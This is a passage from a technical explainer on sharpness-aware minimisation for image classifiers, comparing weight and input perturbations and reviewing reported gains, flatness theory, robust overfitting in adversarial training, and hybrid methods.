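The earlier linear classifier, with weights (2, −1) and input (1, 1), shows how the two kinds of perturbation differ. A Euclidean input perturbation of size 0.1 lowers the margin by 0.1 times the length of the weight vector, or 0.22. A weight perturbation of size 0.1 lowers it by 0.1 times the length of the input, or 0.14. If all the weights double, the first reduction doubles too, but the second stays the same.

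Input perturbations therefore penalise large weights, including useful ones, whereas weight perturbations only require a larger margin. In the problem with one useful coordinate and 999 useless ones, weight perturbations would lower every example's margin by nearly the same amount and would not single out the useful weight. The model could achieve the larger margin by scaling up all its weights, which is one reason to keep weight decay. The two effects are less distinct in deep networks, because each layer's output is the next layer's input.

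### Gains on full datasets

SAM reduced clean error in all 15 combinations of network and augmentation that Foret and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, and in all 15 on CIFAR-100. PGD training, by contrast, had raised clean error on CIFAR-10. With SAM, the error of a wide network with basic augmentation fell from 3.5% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.8% to 16.5% on CIFAR-100. The gain was smallest where other regularisers were already strong, and the CIFAR-100 error of the most heavily regularised network fell only from 10.6% to 10.3%.

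On ImageNet, the effect on overfitting is easier to see. These are the clean errors with ordinary training and with SAM:

| Network | 100 epochs | 200 epochs | 400 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.9% → 22.5% | 22.3% → 21.4% | 22.3% → 20.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 21.2% → 20.2% | 20.9% → 19.4% | 22.3% → 19.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 20.4% → 19.2% | 20.3% → 18.5% | 20.9% → 18.4% |

Between 200 and 400 epochs, ordinary training made the two larger networks worse, while SAM kept improving them. SAM takes twice as much computation per epoch, so a fair comparison is between its error after 100 epochs and that of ordinary training after 200. SAM's error is then 0.7 and 1.1 points lower on the larger networks but 0.2 points higher on ResNet-50.

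Vision transformers gained much more. A ResNet's structure already assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together, but a vision transformer splits an image into patches and has to learn from data how they relate, so it usually needs pretraining on a larger dataset or heavy augmentation. Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021), in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, trained vision transformers on ImageNet with neither. SAM raised the accuracy of one transformer by 5.3 points and that of an MLP-Mixer, which has even less built-in structure, by 11.0. With SAM, the transformers outperformed ResNets of similar size. As with AdvProp, the gain depended on the architecture as well as on the number of images.

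### Small training sets

Foret and colleagues also fine-tuned an EfficientNet-B7, pretrained on ImageNet, on several other datasets. Setting their errors beside the approximate sizes of the standard training sets gives:

| Dataset | Training images | Ordinary | SAM | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 2,000 | 1.16% | 0.63% | 46% |
| Pets | 3,700 | 4.24% | 3.97% | 6% |
| Aircraft | 6,700 | 8.15% | 6.80% | 17% |
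| Cars | 8,100 | 5.94% | 5.18% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.95% | 0.88% | 7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 7.68% | 7.44% | 3% |
| Food | 76,000 | 7.17% | 7.02% | 2% |

The smaller datasets mostly gained more. But the datasets also differ in subject and difficulty, and the 46% gain for flowers is measured against a very low error rate. With a larger network pretrained on more images, the gain for flowers was 12%.

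Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained a small network from scratch on different-sized samples of MNIST. With all 60,000 digits, accuracy was 97.7% with AdamW, a standard optimiser, and 97.8% with SAM. With only 60 digits, it was 67.5% and 67.8%. SAM therefore had practically no effect here, and plain stochastic gradient descent did slightly better than either at both sizes (97.9% and 68.1%). In their experiments, SAM helped most on a toy problem with spiral-shaped data and few examples.

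### Wrong labels

SAM's largest gains came when some of the training labels were wrong. Foret and colleagues randomly changed a share of the CIFAR-10 training labels, trained a ResNet-32 for 200 epochs and tested it on correctly labelled images:

| Share of labels changed | Ordinary | Mixup | SAM | MentorMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.8% | 93.0% | 95.1% | 95.6% |
| 40% | 68.8% | 90.0% | 93.4% | 94.2% |
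| 60% | 48.2% | 83.8% | 90.5% | 91.3% |
| 80% | 26.2% | 70.2% | 77.9% | 81.0% |

SAM came within about three points of MentorMix, a more complicated method designed specifically for wrong labels. Part of SAM's lead over ordinary training may be due to the 200 epochs of training, which is long enough for networks to memorise many wrong labels. Stopping earlier might have helped ordinary training.

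Fan and colleagues' measurements suggest why SAM resists wrong labels. When they added mislabelled images to a training set, the network ended up in a much sharper minimum, and this usually happened even when the added images amounted to only about 3% of the original set. Memorising a wrong label seems to require finely tuned weights, which a small perturbation disrupts.

### Tests in 2026

In recent experiments, Chen and Zhou found that SAM raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 96.15% to 96.59% on CIFAR-10, from 78.55% to 80.93% on CIFAR-100, and from 57.02% to 62.81% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. SAM removed a similar share of the errors on each dataset, between 11% and 13%. Chen and Zhou first tuned the learning rate and weight decay for SAM and reused them for ordinary training where they could, which may slightly exaggerate the gains.

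Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*, found a similar gain with the same network on CIFAR-100, from 78.31% to 80.17%. The gain was smaller when they fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer, from 88.31% to 89.34%. On CIFAR-10, that transformer went from 98.08% to 98.28%, a difference within the variation between runs.

SAM was less reliable under distribution shift. Wang and colleagues trained networks on images from a single source, such as photographs or sketches, and tested them on images from other sources. SAM lowered accuracy in five of the eight cases, by 0.2 to 0.9 points. Average accuracy still rose on both datasets, but on one of them the whole rise came from a single case, where accuracy went from 38.2% to 47.0%.

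Most of SAM's benefit seems to come late in training. Wang and colleagues trained a network normally for 160 epochs and with SAM for the last 40, and it was nearly as accurate as one trained with SAM for all 200. That schedule needs as many gradient calculations as 240 ordinary epochs, compared with 400 for SAM throughout.

They explain the timing by splitting the rise in loss during the uphill step into ρ times the length of the gradient plus ½ρ² times the curvature in that direction. In a valley with constant curvature, the gradient term is larger whenever the weights are more than ρ/2 from the bottom. SAM therefore mainly penalises steep slopes for most of training, and curvature matters only near the end.

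Wang and colleagues' alternative, LE-SAM, fixes the expected rise in loss instead of the radius, so the uphill step is longer where the slope is gentle. They argue that this removes the slope from the penalty and leaves the curvature. But the update still uses the gradient at an uphill point, as SAM does, and only the distance to that point differs. LE-SAM raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 80.17% to 81.51%, which shows that a variable radius can beat a fixed one, but not that curvature is the reason.

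### Does flatness explain the gains?

SAM does find flatter minima. In one network that Foret and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the largest curvature was about 24 with ordinary training and 1 with SAM. They also proved that, under certain conditions, the test loss is very likely to be at most

worst training loss within ρ + a term that grows with ‖w‖²/ρ²

A larger radius increases the bound's first term and reduces its second, so the bound does not justify making the radius as large as possible.

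The theorem assumes one perturbation for the whole training set. In practice, each batch has its own, and when several processors share a batch, each can compute a separate perturbation for its part. Foret and colleagues found that accuracy tended to be better when fewer examples shared a perturbation. Wang and colleagues cite a related result for a variant called Friendly SAM, whose designers traced most of the benefit to the part of the perturbation that comes from random differences between batches. Neither finding follows from the theorem, which concerns the flatness of the loss on the full training set.

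Flatness also depends on how a network's weights are scaled, even when its outputs stay the same. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give identical outputs, but adding 0.05 to b changes the output by 5% in the first case and 50% in the second. ASAM, a variant of SAM, avoids this problem by scaling the perturbation to the size of the weights. In Wang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, it scored 80.68%, half a point more than SAM.

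Fan and colleagues found a more serious problem for the idea that the flattest solution is the best. They compared networks trained on 60 MNIST digits with networks trained on all 60,000. Both fit the 60 digits, so both solve the small training problem. Fan and colleagues measured flatness by moving the weights in 500 random directions and recording the distance at which the loss on the 60 digits passed a threshold. The networks trained on 60 digits had flatter minima but were far less accurate on test digits. Small subsets of CIFAR-10 gave the same result.

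The best solutions that fit a small sample can be sharp. Training rarely finds them because they occupy a tiny part of weight space, and most other sharp solutions are bad. With more data, the flat but inaccurate solutions no longer fit, which leaves the better ones.

This does not contradict SAM's gains. When Fan and colleagues kept the training set fixed and changed only the optimiser or the batch size, flatter solutions tended to be more accurate, and SAM gave modest improvements. Flatness helps to choose among the solutions that training can reach with the available data, but it does not replace the information in more examples, which may be why SAM added only 0.3 points with 60 digits.

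Sun and Lin studied the question theoretically, asking how much the final weights of a network with one wide hidden layer would change if one training example were left out. If the change is small, the test loss cannot be much higher than the training loss. They proved that when the network can separate two classes with a clear margin and the number of training steps is proportional to the number of examples n, the expected gap between the two losses is at most of order 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

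Their result requires a tiny radius ρ. When every step uses the whole training set, ρ can be at most 1/(ηT²) for a learning rate η and T steps. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, that is 0.00001, or 5,000 times smaller than the usual 0.05. The theorem also covers a radius of zero, which is ordinary gradient descent. In the proof, increasing the radius only raises the bound, so the bound is lowest at zero. The theorem therefore shows no advantage for SAM over ordinary training, as Sun and Lin acknowledge. It also doesn't show that ordinary training is better, because an upper bound may be far from the actual gap.

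### How adversarial training overfits

Input-based adversarial training can itself overfit. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained networks with PGD for longer than necessary and followed their test errors. Robust error reached its lowest point partway through training and then rose, even though the loss on perturbed training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting. The table compares the network at its lowest robust error with the network at the end of training:

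| Dataset | Radius | Robust error, lowest → end | Clean error, same two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% → 45.6% | 10.2% → 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% → 51.4% | 13.9% → 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% → 78.6% | 47.3% → 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% → 85.5% | 37.0% → 50.5% |

On the three smaller datasets, clean error kept falling slightly while robust error rose. On ImageNet both got worse, although the final clean error varied by about 14 points from epoch to epoch. If only clean accuracy matters, clean error is therefore the better guide to when to stop training, because stopping at the lowest robust error would have left clean error 1.4 points higher on CIFAR-100.

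Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, explain how a network can memorise perturbed training examples without losing clean accuracy. The network can give the memorised label to every point within the perturbation radius of a training example and behave like an ordinary accurate classifier almost everywhere else. New examples rarely fall inside those small regions, so clean accuracy does not fall. The network has not memorised labels for the regions around new examples, so perturbing them can still cause errors, and robust accuracy stays low.

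Li and Li proved that, if the classes are far enough apart, this takes only about N × D extra weights for N examples with D input values each. For 1,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, that is about 3 million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A classifier that is also robust on new examples can need a number of weights that grows exponentially with D. They proved that, on one kind of artificial data, adversarial training leads a simple convolutional network to the memorising solution.

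The simplest remedy is early stopping. Rice and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, held out 1,000 training images and kept the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on them. Its robust error on the test images was 46.9%, almost the same as the 46.7% they would have got by using the test images to choose the checkpoint. When trained to the end, the same network had a robust error of 48.8% with cutout, 49.1% with mixup and 55.2% with weight decay, each at the best strength they tried. Only early stopping combined with extra unlabelled images did clearly better, at 40.2%.

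Early stopping also removed most of the apparent advantage of newer defences. With the same network and attack, early-stopped PGD training reached a robust error of 42.3%, compared with the 43.4% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%. With only a few hundred examples, though, a validation set takes a larger share of the data, and its small size makes the validation error a noisy guide to when to stop.

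### Combining both kinds of perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation, introduced in 2020, perturbs the weights as well as the inputs during training to reduce robust overfitting. It first perturbs the inputs with PGD, then moves the weights in a direction that increases the loss on those inputs. It computes the gradient at the moved weights and applies it to the original ones. The weight update is the same as a SAM step, except that each layer's weights move by an amount proportional to their magnitude.

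Training with ten PGD steps already needs 11 gradient calculations per update, and perturbing the weights adds only one more, whereas SAM doubles the computation of ordinary training. Memorising the region around a single training example probably requires finely tuned weights, as memorising a wrong label does, so a weight perturbation should make such memorisation harder.

A model trained this way still has to classify perturbed inputs correctly, so it can lose clean accuracy in the same ways as other models trained on perturbed inputs. The bird classifiers gained from the combination, but SAM has the stronger record on clean accuracy overall. However, SAM is not a defence against adversarial inputs. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a SAM-trained CIFAR-10 network kept only 55.5% accuracy under PGD perturbations of 1/255.

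Sun and Lin's survey lists about twenty variants of SAM. Some reduce the computation by reusing earlier gradients or perturbing only some of the weights, and one applies the idea to LoRA fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images, Wang and colleagues' largest network scored 81.9% with ordinary training, 84.5% with SAM and between 84.5% and 85.9% with five variants. The best variant's gain over ordinary training was about one and a half times SAM's. The variants are much less certain to help with a few hundred examples.
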